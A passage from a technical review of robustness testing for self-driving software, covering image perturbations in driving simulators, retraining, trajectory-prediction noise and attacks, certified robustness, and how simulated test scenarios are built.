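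The lane-keeping network was a version of DAVE-2 that also controls the throttle. The team trained one network in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Donkey Car models a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. With unaltered images, both networks completed all ten test roads. The team then tested each perturbation at five intensities on the ten roads, for a total of 50 runs per perturbation in each simulator. A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds.

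In a separate offline test on computer-generated street scenes, the team evaluated SegFormer, a network that labels each pixel of an image as road, vehicle and so on. They scored it by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover together. A perfect score is 1. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the five intensities.

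| Perturbation | Segmentation score | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
| Impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Poisson noise (fine grain) | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| False colour (swapped or inverted colour channels) | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
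| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Shifted image | Not tested | 20% | 64% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Snow caused 35 failures in 50 runs in Udacity and two in Donkey Car, while changing the contrast caused five in Udacity and 24 in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the larger number of failures in Udacity to its vehicle model, which simulates wheel friction, whereas Donkey Car's simpler model moves the car directly. This cannot explain why contrast caused more failures in Donkey Car. The simulators also look different, and each had its own trained network, so the experiment does not separate the effects of vehicle model, appearance and network. Results differ between simulators in other kinds of test too, but here the difference reverses the ranking of the two perturbations.

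The results for the segmentation network did not predict the driving results. Snow barely affected the network's score but was among the worst perturbations for the Udacity car. Impulse noise cut the score from 0.66 to 0.41, but the cars almost always kept their lanes under it. The two tests used different networks and images, so they do not cleanly compare offline with closed-loop testing. They still give good reason not to assume that an image change harmless to one learned component will be harmless to another.

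The very low success rate with shifted images in Udacity may have the same cause as the false reports in *DeepTest*. A network that treats the shift as a change in the car's position will steer to compensate and drive off centre.

A car can pass a test even when the perturbation greatly changes how it drives. With Poisson noise, the Udacity car completed all 50 runs, but its average time fell from 97 seconds to 50, so it was driving almost twice as fast. Its jitter, which measures how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes relative to the lane width, rose from 2.8% to 9.4%. With zigzag lines, the car also passed every run, but its jitter was six times the normal level.

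Averaging over intensities also hides how performance changes with intensity. The benchmark has a column labelled as the standard deviation of the success rate, with values as high as 258. That is impossible for percentages, but the values fit the variance divided by ten. If that reading is right, only one pattern matches the 46% for increased saturation in Donkey Car: the car completed every road at two of the intensities, three roads at another and none at the remaining two. All 27 failures were timeouts. The 46% average describes none of the five settings, and a developer would learn more from the intensity at which the car began to fail.

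### Retraining on perturbed images

Developers can also train on perturbed images. *DeepTest* retrained Epoch on images with artificial fog and rain, and the network's error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10. But the same filters produced the training and test images, so the network may have learned to cope only with those filters.

For a harder test, Lambertenghi and colleagues had their Udacity network drive two new roads with perturbed images while a conventional controller with access to the car's true position recorded the correct commands. They trained the network for one more round on these data, then tested it in the simulator's own weather, which was absent from its training data.

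| Simulated conditions | Failures before | Failures after | Reported success before | Reported success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 3 | 64% | 78% |
| Dawn | 6 | 5 | 57% | 64% |
| Rain | 8 | 3 | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | 9 | 3 | 35% | 78% |
| Fog | 12 | 6 | 14% | 57% |
| Moonlight | 11 | 3 | 21% | 78% |
| Dark and overcast | 7 | 2 | 5% | 85% |

The 5% success rate in the table for dark and overcast conditions is almost certainly a misprint, probably for 50%. The team describes 15 test roads, but every other success rate fits 14. For instance, five failures in 14 runs give 64%, and 12 give 14%. Seven failures would give 50%. The claimed gain of "up to 80%" depends on the 5% figure. If the starting rate was 50%, that gain is about 35 percentage points, and the largest gain in the table is the 57 points under moonlight.

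That is still a substantial improvement, but it isn't clear how much came from the perturbations. The retrained network had also seen two extra roads, and it did better in clear conditions, where resistance to fog and noise should not matter. The original network was steering while the controller recorded, so the new data included off-centre positions and the commands that lead back from them, which would help in any weather. Isolating the benefit of the perturbations would require retraining a second network on unaltered images collected on the same roads in the same way.

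The retrained car also wobbled more. Its jitter rose from 2.3% to 5.2% in clear conditions and increased in every other condition except fog. The team regards this as a drawback of retraining. Some of the rise could come from a difference in which roads were counted, because the team measured jitter only in successful runs, and the retrained car completed roads on which the original had failed.

The weather was simulated. Udacity draws rain and snow as particles, and the team made the four darkest conditions by changing the sky and the strength of the light. The training perturbations included snow, fog and brightness filters, so some of the test conditions were not entirely new to the network. The segmentation network's score in rain rose from 0.385 to 0.650 after similar retraining, but that rain was also computer-generated. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept that the gains may not carry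 over to real roads. Their results support the narrower claim that training on simple image filters can help a network in a simulator's more elaborate weather.

### Intensity, realism and delay

The intensity scale rests on human judgement. For the 2025 benchmark, the team strengthened each effect until they could no longer understand the scene, then divided the range below that point into five equal steps. Leonhard and colleagues later had three assessors do this independently and set the limit by their agreement. This makes the limit less arbitrary, but the steps still have no physical unit. Fog at level three does not correspond to a visibility in metres, so a tester can't compare it with an operational design domain that excludes visibility below, say, 100 m. The levels also aren't matched in severity across effects, so the failure rate under level-three fog can't be compared with the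 failure rate under level-three noise.

The readability check removes images that nobody could drive from, but it still admits some that no working camera would produce, such as images with swapped colour channels, in which the road remains perfectly legible. The Udacity car's failures on these images are useful because they show the developer that the network depends on colour, but the 24% success rate does not measure how often a car would fail in service. Estimating that would require knowing how often each condition occurs and how strong it is when it does, and a list of filters collected from research papers includes neither.

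Even the natural-looking perturbations reproduce only some of the weather's effects. A snow filter changes the camera image but doesn't reduce the tyres' grip. If the filter treats each frame separately, the flakes also don't move continuously from one frame to the next. Leonhard and colleagues add this motion with overlays taken from video and with simulated drops that stick to the lens and slide down it.

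Their tool can also search for difficult combinations of road and perturbation. But each test applies only one type of perturbation, while real snow often comes with poor light and a wet lens. The search needs a ranking of perturbations from mild to severe, which the team obtained by running DAVE-2 through 2,450 scenarios in the same two simulators. Since the order of snow and contrast differed between those simulators, a single ranking could easily misdirect the search when testing another network.

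The *DeepTest* team had already combined transformations in 2017, and found that the search made it impossible to filter out individual invalid ones. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) instead combines faults across sensors. It replays each CARLA route with a corrupted camera, a corrupted lidar (a laser distance sensor) or both for the whole drive. This can show whether a second sensor compensates for a corrupted camera, which a test of a camera-only network cannot do.

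To test directly whether artificial fog affects a network as real fog does, a tester could film the same road in clear weather and in fog, apply the fog filter to the clear film, and compare the network's steering on the two foggy versions. *DeepRoad* prints real and generated frames so that readers can judge the resemblance, but this only checks how the images look to people. Ghalan and colleagues' experience with two kinds of synthetic fog suggests that a visual check is not enough. *DRIVE-C* (2026) provides matched pairs of clean and degraded driving clips, with 12 types of corruption at five severities. These pairs make it easier to compare networks fairly, but the corruptions are still artificial.

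In closed-loop tests, altering an image also delays the steering commands, and late commands can make a car weave. If the filter takes 10 milliseconds, a car travelling at 72 km/h moves 20 cm before the network receives the image. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that most filters took less than 10 milliseconds, but their 33.3-millisecond limit assumes that the driving network itself takes no time. Some of the added jitter could therefore come from the delay. The delay is unlikely to explain the snow failures, however, since the same filter ran in both simulators and the car did far better in Donkey Car, which leaves less time between frames.

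### Tests on larger driving models

The version of DAVE-2 in the benchmark had only eight layers and a single camera. The failures with snow and contrast occurred in two small networks trained on simulated roads, so the failure rates and the ranking of perturbations may not apply to current driving models.

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, tested more recent systems on 5,689 frames from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. UniAD and VAD are end-to-end networks that plan a path from camera images. DriveVLM and OpenEMMA are vision-language models, which first describe the scene in words. Liao and colleagues rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from their published descriptions, so the results may not match those of the original systems. The table gives the percentage of planned paths that led to a collision. The percentages for corrupted conditions are averaged over three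 severities.

| System | Clean | Dark | Fog | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| VAD | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| DriveVLM | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

UniAD had the lowest collision rate of the four on clean images but the highest with motion blur, nine times its clean rate. Newer and larger networks can therefore still be vulnerable to simple image corruption. But the test was offline, so it does not show how UniAD would have driven.

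Liao and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models are more robust to sensor corruption. This is true by their main measure, which divides each system's collision rate by its own rate on clean images. OpenEMMA does very well on this measure because it already collided often on clean images. The absolute collision rates are mixed, and VAD collided less often than either vision-language model in the dark and in fog.

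OpenEMMA's steadiness may also have little to do with vision. Besides one camera image, it receives the car's speed and the curvature of its path over the previous five seconds. If it mostly extends that past motion, corrupting the image will have little effect, as with a network that always steers straight ahead. A tester could check by replacing the image with a blank one. An unchanged collision rate would suggest that the model hardly uses its camera.

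There is less closed-loop evidence on current models. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) evaluates test-time adaptation, in which a network adjusts its own parameters while driving, without human labels. Five end-to-end models drove ten Bench2Drive routes under the strongest level of Gaussian noise, and all five had higher driving scores with adaptation. However, where the researchers had tried several configurations of a model, they reported the one with the highest score after adaptation, which favours their method. The results are also weak evidence about fog or glare, because they cover only ten routes and one type of noise.

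A car can respond safely to a bad image by slowing down or handing over to a person, provided that the system's confidence falls when its accuracy does. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore measures both accuracy and calibration under camera corruption. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The models tested have up to 10 billion parameters and include Alpamayo 1.5, a version of the NVIDIA model described earlier. Pass rates for lane keeping don't show whether a car had a good reason to slow down. In the 2025 benchmark, a car that slows down in thick fog and exceeds the time limit fails in the same way as one that stops for no reason.

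### Patterns designed to mislead

These tests apply changes without regard to which would hurt a particular network most, whereas adversarial tests search for those changes. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020) designed images for a roadside billboard that make a DAVE steering network deviate from its course. Someone could design misleading road markings the same way. A successful test proves that a harmful pattern exists, which matters for security because an attacker needs only one. It does not estimate how well the car would cope with ordinary billboards or worn paint, because the designer searched for a pattern that would mislead this network.

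Leonhard and colleagues take an approach in between, with a tool that can find the parts of an image that most influence the network and place raindrops there. Real raindrops are not concentrated on those parts, so a failure rate from this mode will probably overstate the danger of an ordinary shower.

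## Changing the inputs to trajectory prediction

The prediction component of a modular car works from a map and a set of tracks, each a series of positions that the perception software has assigned to the same road user. Testers alter the tracks or the map in recorded scenes and compare the component's forecasts before and after.

### Clean recordings and live perception

The tracks in public datasets are much better than those a car can produce while driving. The makers of Argoverse 2 recorded traffic with a fleet of sensor-equipped cars, then combined and smoothed the measurements offline. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset includes objects up to 250 m away, some beyond the sensor range of a single car. Offline software can also use later frames. If a van hides a cyclist for a second, the software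 can fill the gap once the cyclist reappears.

A deployed trajectory predictor has only what perception has produced so far. The detector may miss a cyclist for a while, so the track has a gap or starts late. When two cars pass close together, the tracker may swap their identities. Every estimated position contains some error, which usually grows with distance from the sensors. The map may be out of date, or the car may be building it from its own sensor data as it drives. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing benchmarks for assuming that perception is free of such errors.

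### Measuring change scene by scene

Suppose a predictor has an average displacement error of 1.0 m in each of two scenes. After a perturbation, the error is 0.5 m in one and 1.5 m in the other. The mean across the two scenes is still 1.0 m, so a tester who looks only at the mean would wrongly conclude that the perturbation had no effect.

The mean absolute change avoids this by dropping the sign of each change before averaging:

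$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\text{minADE}(f(\tilde{x}_i), y_i) - \text{minADE}(f(x_i), y_i)\,\right|$$

Here *f* is the predictor, x_i the original scene, x̃_i the perturbed scene and y_i what the road user did next. In the example, Abs(Δ) is 0.5 m. The measure comes from *CausalAgents* (2022), and *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) also uses it.

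Comparing prediction error on original and altered inputs can miss a change in the forecast. If a forecast moves from 1 m left of the true path to 1 m right of it, the error is the same and the scene contributes zero. The comparison can also show a change when the alteration had no effect, because some predictors draw their guesses at random and give slightly different errors on identical inputs. A tester can run the predictor twice on unaltered scenes to find out how much of the result is chance.

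### Noise on past positions

Salehi and colleagues tested five predictors trained on clean Argoverse 2 tracks. They added random errors to the positions of road users within range of the car's own sensors. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.1% of the distance from the car, which is 3 cm at 30 m and 14 cm at the 140 m limit. They perturbed speed and heading by the same rule, so the heading error at 140 m was about 8°.

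For road users that were hidden or too far away, they assumed that another vehicle reported the position by radio, using vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. The sending vehicle's estimate of its own position is inexact, which adds errors to its reports, with a standard deviation of up to 2 m in the main tests. The table gives results for DeMo++, the most recent of the five predictors.

| Noise | Average error, best of six (m) | Average error, most probable guess (m) | Miss rate, best of six |
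|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 1.50 | 12% |
| Own sensors only | 0.86 | 1.77 | 16% |
| With V2X noise of 0.1 m | 0.95 | 1.91 | 17% |
| With V2X noise of 0.5 m | 1.33 | 2.64 | 23% |
| With V2X noise of 1.0 m | 1.82 | 3.54 | 28% |
| With V2X noise of 2.0 m | 2.46 | 4.79 | 33% |

Salehi and colleagues describe the predictors as relatively robust to sensor noise. That seems generous, since sensor noise alone raised DeMo++'s best-of-six error by 41%. With V2X noise, the error of the most sensitive predictor grew up to sixfold.

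Jost and colleagues found far smaller effects. They added noise to tracks from nuScenes, and at the higher of two levels (0.4, presumably in metres) the error of two predictors, QEANet and LAformer, changed by only about 2%. The predictors and the error measures differ, but the sampling rate probably matters as well. If each position has an independent error σ, the speed calculated from two successive positions has an error of

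$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t}$$

where Δt is the time between them. With σ = 0.4 m, that is 1.1 m/s at nuScenes' standard two samples a second but 5.7 m/s at Argoverse 2's ten. Noise levels in metres are therefore hard to compare between datasets.

The same formula shows why independent noise is a poor model of tracking errors. A car travelling at 36 km/h and sampled ten times a second moves 1 m between samples. If every position has an independent error of 1 m, the car appears to move backwards in about a quarter of the steps. Real tracking errors tend to persist from one sample to the next, because trackers smooth their output. Errors in V2X reports probably persist too. If the sending car places itself 2 m too far left, it will probably still do so a tenth of a second later, so the whole reported track shifts sideways. The track still looks smooth but may be in the wrong lane.

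Salehi and colleagues recommend retraining on noisy tracks. Their two retrained predictors had errors no more than about 1.2 times the clean level with V2X noise of up to 2 m, and 1.5 times with noise of 5 m, which is far above anything in their training data. But a five-second history has 50 positions, and averaging 50 independent errors of 2 m leaves an error of only 0.28 m. A network can learn to average, but averaging does not reduce a shift that all 50 positions share. The retrained predictors may therefore cope much less well with real V2X reports, where positions can share such a shift.

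The alternative tested was a Kalman filter, which estimates a road user's true position by combining each measurement with a prediction based on previous motion. With the filter, 2 m of noise raised prediction errors to 2.5 times the clean level for DeMo++ and 4 times for Forecast-MAE. But the filter was tuned for position errors of 0.3 m, so at 2 m or 5 m it gave far too much weight to the measurements. It was also applied only to the road user whose path the network was forecasting. A filter matched to the noise might have done considerably better.

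Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, trained on errors that persist. In their noise model, each error keeps part of the previous one:

$$n_{t+1} = (1 - \theta\,\Delta t)\,n_t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t$$

where ξ_t is fresh random noise and θ sets how quickly old errors fade. They tested on the output of a real tracker following pedestrians in surveillance video. A predictor called VISTA had an average best-of-20 error of 1.56 m after training on clean tracks, 0.92 m after training with independent noise and 0.64 m with persistent noise. For another, MART, the figures were 0.79, 0.60 and 0.58 m, so persistence hardly mattered.

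Filtering also did better here than in the Argoverse 2 tests. On the same video, a Kalman filter cut VISTA's error to 0.69 m, while training on the tracker's output cut it to 0.91 m. For MART and a third predictor, training on tracker output worked better than filtering. A developer can't assume either remedy will work better without trying both on the tracker the car will use.

### Missing and swapped tracks

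An identity swap looks quite different from noise. Suppose two cars drive side by side in lanes 3.5 m wide and the tracker exchanges their identities. Each track then jumps 3.5 m sideways in a tenth of a second, which implies a sideways speed of 126 km/h. If the tracker smooths the jump over a second or so, the predictor receives a track that resembles a quick lane change, although the car never left its lane.

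Da Silva Martins and colleagues partly address the ambiguity that precedes a swap. When several detections could belong to one track, they give the predictor a larger uncertainty for that position. For example, two equally likely detections 1 m apart add a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Their method doesn't cover gaps in tracks or completed swaps. The real tracker output they use probably contains both, mixed with other errors, so their results can't show how much either one harms prediction.

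The V2X experiments don't test gaps in the position data either, because Salehi and colleagues assume perfect communication. Whenever the car's own sensors lose a road user, a radio report arrives at once, so the predictor always has a position, even if it is inaccurate.

*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025), a platform for training and testing predictors under equal conditions, provides some evidence on tracks that start late. The team shortened the histories in Argoverse 2 from 4.5 to 1.5 seconds. At four samples a second, Wayformer's average best-of-six error rose from 0.83 to 0.92 m and ADAPT's from 0.73 to 0.82 m. FJMP's error fell slightly, and AutoBot's fell from 2.32 to 1.48 m. AutoBot's results also varied widely when the team changed the training scenes, so its apparent improvement may be partly chance.

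The team trained a separate version of each predictor for each history length, so the results show how much information the extra three seconds contain, but not what happens when a predictor trained on long histories is given a short one. To measure that, a tester could delete positions from clean tracks, or exchange two tracks at a chosen moment, and record how the error grows with the length of the gap.

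### Removing other road users

Predictors take account of surrounding traffic because drivers do. *CausalAgents* tested whether they respond to the road users that matter. People marked which road users in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset were causal, meaning relevant to the behaviour being predicted, and the team deleted the others. Deleting a car parked two streets away, for example, should not change the forecast. According to Jost and colleagues, the predictors were highly sensitive to these deletions, and some forecasts improved.

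Jost and colleagues repeated the test with newer predictors. Deleting non-causal road users changed the error by an average of 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, while deleting causal ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. Both predictors therefore respond much more to causal road users, but non-causal ones still affect their predictions.

They also used Shapley values to calculate how much each road user helps or harms a forecast. A road user's Shapley value is the average change in error from adding it to the scene, over all possible combinations of others already present. The next table shows the average best-guess error with everyone present, with only the road users that helped, and with only the road user being predicted. BeTop predicts two road users jointly, so the last condition keeps both.

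| Predictor | Dataset | Everyone (m) | Only those that helped (m) | Nobody else (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Jost and colleagues conclude that many road users make forecasts worse, and that this harm nearly cancels the benefit of the helpful ones. That fits QEANet, whose forecasts improve by 6 cm when it uses the surrounding traffic and would improve by another 9 cm if it ignored the harmful part. But MTR and EDA don't fit this conclusion, because their forecasts improve by 17 to 19 cm with the traffic and would improve by less than 1 cm more if they ignored part of it.

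The errors in the middle column also overstate the benefit of the selection, because the team used the true future to decide which road users helped. Even if every road user's influence were random, keeping only those that happened to reduce the error would improve the score. Chance appears to play a large part. When the team trained QEANet five times on the same data, the five versions disagreed about which road users were helpful about as much as random choice would predict. This disagreement is a concern in itself, since two copies of a component with nearly the same benchmark score may respond to different cars.

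A changed forecast may be the correct response to a changed input. Suppose a recorded driver brakes for a pedestrian, and the tester deletes the pedestrian from the input. A good predictor should now forecast that the driver continues, but the recording still shows the driver braking, so this forecast gets a larger error than one that still predicts braking.

Whether the recorded trajectory is still the right answer after a pedestrian is deleted depends on what the deletion represents. If it represents a missed detection, the pedestrian is still on the road and the driver will still brake, so the recording remains correct and the large changes in prediction when causal road users are deleted measure a real danger. If it represents a different scene without the pedestrian, the recording is no longer a valid reference. Deleting only non-causal road users largely avoids this problem, provided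 humans have labeled them correctly.

Jost and colleagues also tried to make predictors less sensitive by adding a module that limits how much information about surrounding traffic gets through. The change after deleting non-causal road users fell from 12.7% to 11.6% for MTR and from 17.0% to 14.8% for EDA. They also count the smaller change after deleting causal road users as an improvement, but a predictor that ignored all other traffic would show no change on either test. The module improved ordinary accuracy for MTR and EDA but increased LAformer's average error by about 4 cm, although it cut LAformer's response to noise by two-thirds.

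### Map errors and unfamiliar roads

To study realistic map errors, a tester can replace the surveyed map with one that a network draws from the car's sensor data. *Uncertainty Matters* (Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) did this on nuScenes with the HiVT predictor. With the surveyed map, the average best-of-six error was 0.336 m and the miss rate was 5.4%. With maps from three onboard networks, the error ranged from 0.379 to 0.406 m and the miss rate from 8.5% to 9.9%.

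A better map score did not always mean better forecasts. MapTRv2 produced more accurate maps than its predecessor MapTR (0.55 against 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect), but forecasts based on them were slightly worse. The version that also mapped lane centrelines gave the best forecasts of the three, although its map score was lower than MapTRv2's.

Map errors, like tracking errors, are correlated. If poor calibration shifts one point of a lane line, it probably shifts the neighbouring points too. Gogoi and colleagues therefore gave the predictor an estimate of how errors along each line are correlated, which brought its average error to within 2% of its result with the surveyed map. The predictor had been trained on maps generated on board, so it had already adapted to their errors. One trained only on surveyed maps might do worse when the car first has to generate its own.

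Road geometry can also be correct but unfamiliar. A tester could bend a straight road in the map and move the recorded tracks with it, but the new scene has to be possible. A car at 72 km/h on a bend with a radius of 30 m would need a sideways acceleration of

$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{20^2}{30} = 13.3 \text{ m/s}^2$$

which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. If the tester doesn't slow the car down, the predictor gets a history that no driver could produce.

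Schumann and colleagues took predictors trained on Argoverse 2, a dataset from American cities, and tested them on rounD, a dataset of real German roundabouts. Wayformer's average error was 3.2 m, compared with 1.4 m for a version trained on roundabouts. FJMP's was 5.8 m, compared with 2.0 m. After brief extra training on rounD, Wayformer's error fell to 1.3 m. The country, driving habits and recording method changed along with the road layout, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the layout.

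Metamorphic testing can check a trajectory predictor without a recording of where the pedestrian actually went. In *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*, Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024) mirror or rescale both the map and a pedestrian's track. The forecasts should change in the same way. Their predictor draws 20 possible paths at random, so its forecasts vary between runs. They run it eight times on the original scene to measure this variation, and record a violation if the forecasts for the altered scene differ by significantly more.

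The test's 5% significance level should produce some violations even for a faultless predictor. The test also runs the altered scene only once and compares that run with all eight original runs, so one unusual draw can cause eight violations. Mirroring has a further problem for cars, because it puts traffic on an American street on the left, and a predictor trained only on right-hand traffic may justifiably change its forecast.

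### Worst-case but possible histories

An adversarial test searches for the history that misleads a predictor most, which random noise is unlikely to produce. Schumann and colleagues start from a recorded history and use the predictor's gradients to find small changes in the vehicle's acceleration and steering that would increase the forecast error. Because they alter these controls and not the positions directly, the result is a path a vehicle could drive. They also limit how far any position may move and constrain the altered future, so that the recorded future remains a fair comparison. The test represents a driver who moves in an unlucky or deliberately misleading way.

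They ran the attack on predictors trained on rounD. The table gives the average best-of-six error when the attacker targets the predictor itself.

| Predictor | No attack (m) | Up to 0.25 m | Up to 0.5 m | Up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.32 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.48 | 14.47 | 14.49 |
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 10.18 | 10.16 | 10.23 |

Wayformer was the most accurate of the three on unaltered histories, and ADAPT was by far the most robust. As expected, ADAPT's error grew with the size of the change, and attacks designed for other predictors did little harm.

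The other two rows are odd because AutoBot's error was 14.5 m whether the attacker could move positions by 25 cm or 1 m, and whether the attack targeted AutoBot, ADAPT or Wayformer. Schumann and colleagues infer that an attacker wouldn't need access to the model in a particular car. But if the attack's search were causing the error, a larger limit should increase it, and the targeted model should be affected most. Something common to all the altered data, such as the smoothing that the attack applies to every track, could explain the pattern better. Running the same procedure with a limit of zero would settle the question. Until somebody does, the eightfold increases are a doubtful measure of vulnerability.

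### What a certificate guarantees

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, since a better attack might succeed. Certification aims to show that no attack up to a given size can succeed. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies pedestrian forecasts using randomized smoothing.

The method makes many copies of a pedestrian's history (and those of the people nearby), adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, and runs the predictor on all of them. It then counts how many forecasts are "safe", meaning within a chosen distance *s* of the path the pedestrian really took. From this count it calculates a cautious lower estimate *p* of the probability that a noisy copy gives a safe forecast. The certified radius is

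$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.4 m and *p* is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and *R* is 0.51 m.

A small change to the history only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds overlap. The share of safe forecasts therefore can't fall abruptly. In the worst case, a change of size *R* lowers that share from *p* to one half.

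The radius limits the combined change to all input positions. Zhang and colleagues use eight past positions, and the largest radius in their street-scene example is 0.73 m. An attacker could move one position by the full 0.73 m, or all eight equally by up to 0.73/√8 = 0.26 m each. If three other pedestrians shift equally as well, there are 32 positions and the limit is 0.13 m each. The certificate covers any kind of error within the radius, so unlike retraining on independent noise, it also covers errors that persist along the track.

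The theorem's guarantee within that budget is fairly weak. With 99.9% confidence, at least half of the noisy copies will still give a safe forecast. The theorem doesn't bound the path that the algorithm finally selects. It applies only to the smoothed predictor at one recorded moment, not to the original predictor or to pedestrians in general.

"Safe" is also a loose term here. In the main street-scene tests, it meant that the best of 20 forecasts had an average error of at most 2 m, which can be the difference between standing on the kerb and in the road. A stricter version of the certificate requires nearly all forecasts to be safe, with a target of 99% for each noisy copy. In an example with one pedestrian, two of the four predictors got no certificate when the threshold *s* was 2 m, though one of them, AgentFormer, reached a radius of 0.25 m at a threshold of 3 m and 0.70 m at 5 m. The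 other two reached 0.73 m at every threshold, which is the most that the chosen noise and number of copies allow.

A moving car can't calculate these certificates, because the calculation requires the pedestrian's true future path. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. The main tests used 10,000 copies per scene. HiVT took 24 milliseconds per prediction in the tests by Tran and colleagues, and at that speed a predictor would take four minutes to process the copies one after another. More noise gives larger radii but can reduce accuracy. MemoNet's average error rose from 0.21 m without smoothing to 0.59 m at the highest noise level, although two other predictors became slightly more accurate.

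### Whether the plan changes

None of these experiments used a planner, so they don't show whether a changed forecast would have changed how the car drove. The size of the average change gives a rough idea. Deleting non-causal road users changed MTR's error by about 9 cm, while Bouzidi and colleagues found that a car with a contingency planner drove noticeably worse only once the average forecast error reached about 1.3 m. But an average of 9 cm could come from changes of 3 m in three scenes out of a hundred, and those could be the dangerous scenes, so testers should report the largest changes along with the mean.

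A more direct offline check is to give both forecasts to the planner and compare the resulting paths and braking. This would separate harmless changes from harmful ones with little extra computation, but it covers only one planning step. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 72 km/h moves 2 m before the next forecast, which may correct the plan if only one forecast was bad. However, a persistent error, such as a track that stays in the wrong lane, can produce the same wrong plan at every step, and only a closed-loop test shows how the car behaves as a result.

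## Simulated scenario tests: how they are built and what they leave out

A closed-loop test needs a road, traffic and a situation that could cause a failure. In simulation, the tester specifies all three in a scenario, so the results depend on which scenarios the tester chooses.

### From a sentence to a runnable test

Suppose a developer wants to know how an automated car handles a motorway cut-in, in which a slower car in the next lane moves into the automated car's lane a short distance ahead. A simulator can't run a verbal description, so the tester turns it into parameters, gives each one a range, and picks one value from each range.

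| Parameter | Range | One test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80–130 km/h | 108 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 50–120 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 5–60 m | 30 m |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5–2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Braking by the other car afterwards | 0–8 m/s² | None |

Engineers call a scenario described in a sentence a functional scenario, one with ranges of values a logical scenario, and one with a single set of values a concrete scenario. The tester writes the concrete scenario in a file format such as OpenSCENARIO and adds a road map, the weather and a test oracle. The file also needs a trigger for manoeuvres such as another car moving into the automated car's lane. The tester usually starts this manoeuvre when the gap between the cars reaches 30 m, because if it started at a fixed time, a slow automated car would still be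 far behind.

In this test the automated car closes the gap at 10 m/s. If it starts to brake after one second, 20 m are left, and it needs a steady deceleration of

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2d} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 20} = 2.5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

which is gentle. With a starting gap of 15 m, only 5 m would be left after one second, and the car would need 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage even on dry asphalt. The same sentence therefore covers trivial tests and impossible ones, and the pass rate over the whole range depends on where the tester set the limits.

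Testing every combination of parameter values is rarely practical. Ten values for each of the five parameters give 100,000 tests, which at 20 seconds each would take 23 days on one simulator running in real time. Adding rain, darkness or a third car would multiply the number of tests again.

### Where scenarios come from

Experts can write scenarios from traffic rules, the operational design domain and their own experience. They can include events no one has recorded, but only if they think of them. Crash reports supply situations that have hurt people, but they seldom give exact speeds and gaps, so the tester has to reconstruct them. The reports also describe the failures of human drivers, so they would not have led PilotNet's developers to test what happened when the banners around their demonstration course changed.

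Recordings of traffic contain exact movements, but turning them into tests takes a lot of work. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) used an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. A database search returned 685 dangerous cut-ins, of which three were crashes. An earlier project had reviewed the first 209 near-crashes with usable data and kept 51, and Olleja's team could reconstruct 38 of those. Annotators marked the other car's position in the video by hand because the radar data had gaps.

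Those 38 are not a random sample of dangerous cut-ins, because the American study had found its events mainly through signs such as hard braking. Drivers who eased off early would usually not appear in the database, nor would drivers who never noticed the other car but avoided a crash by luck.

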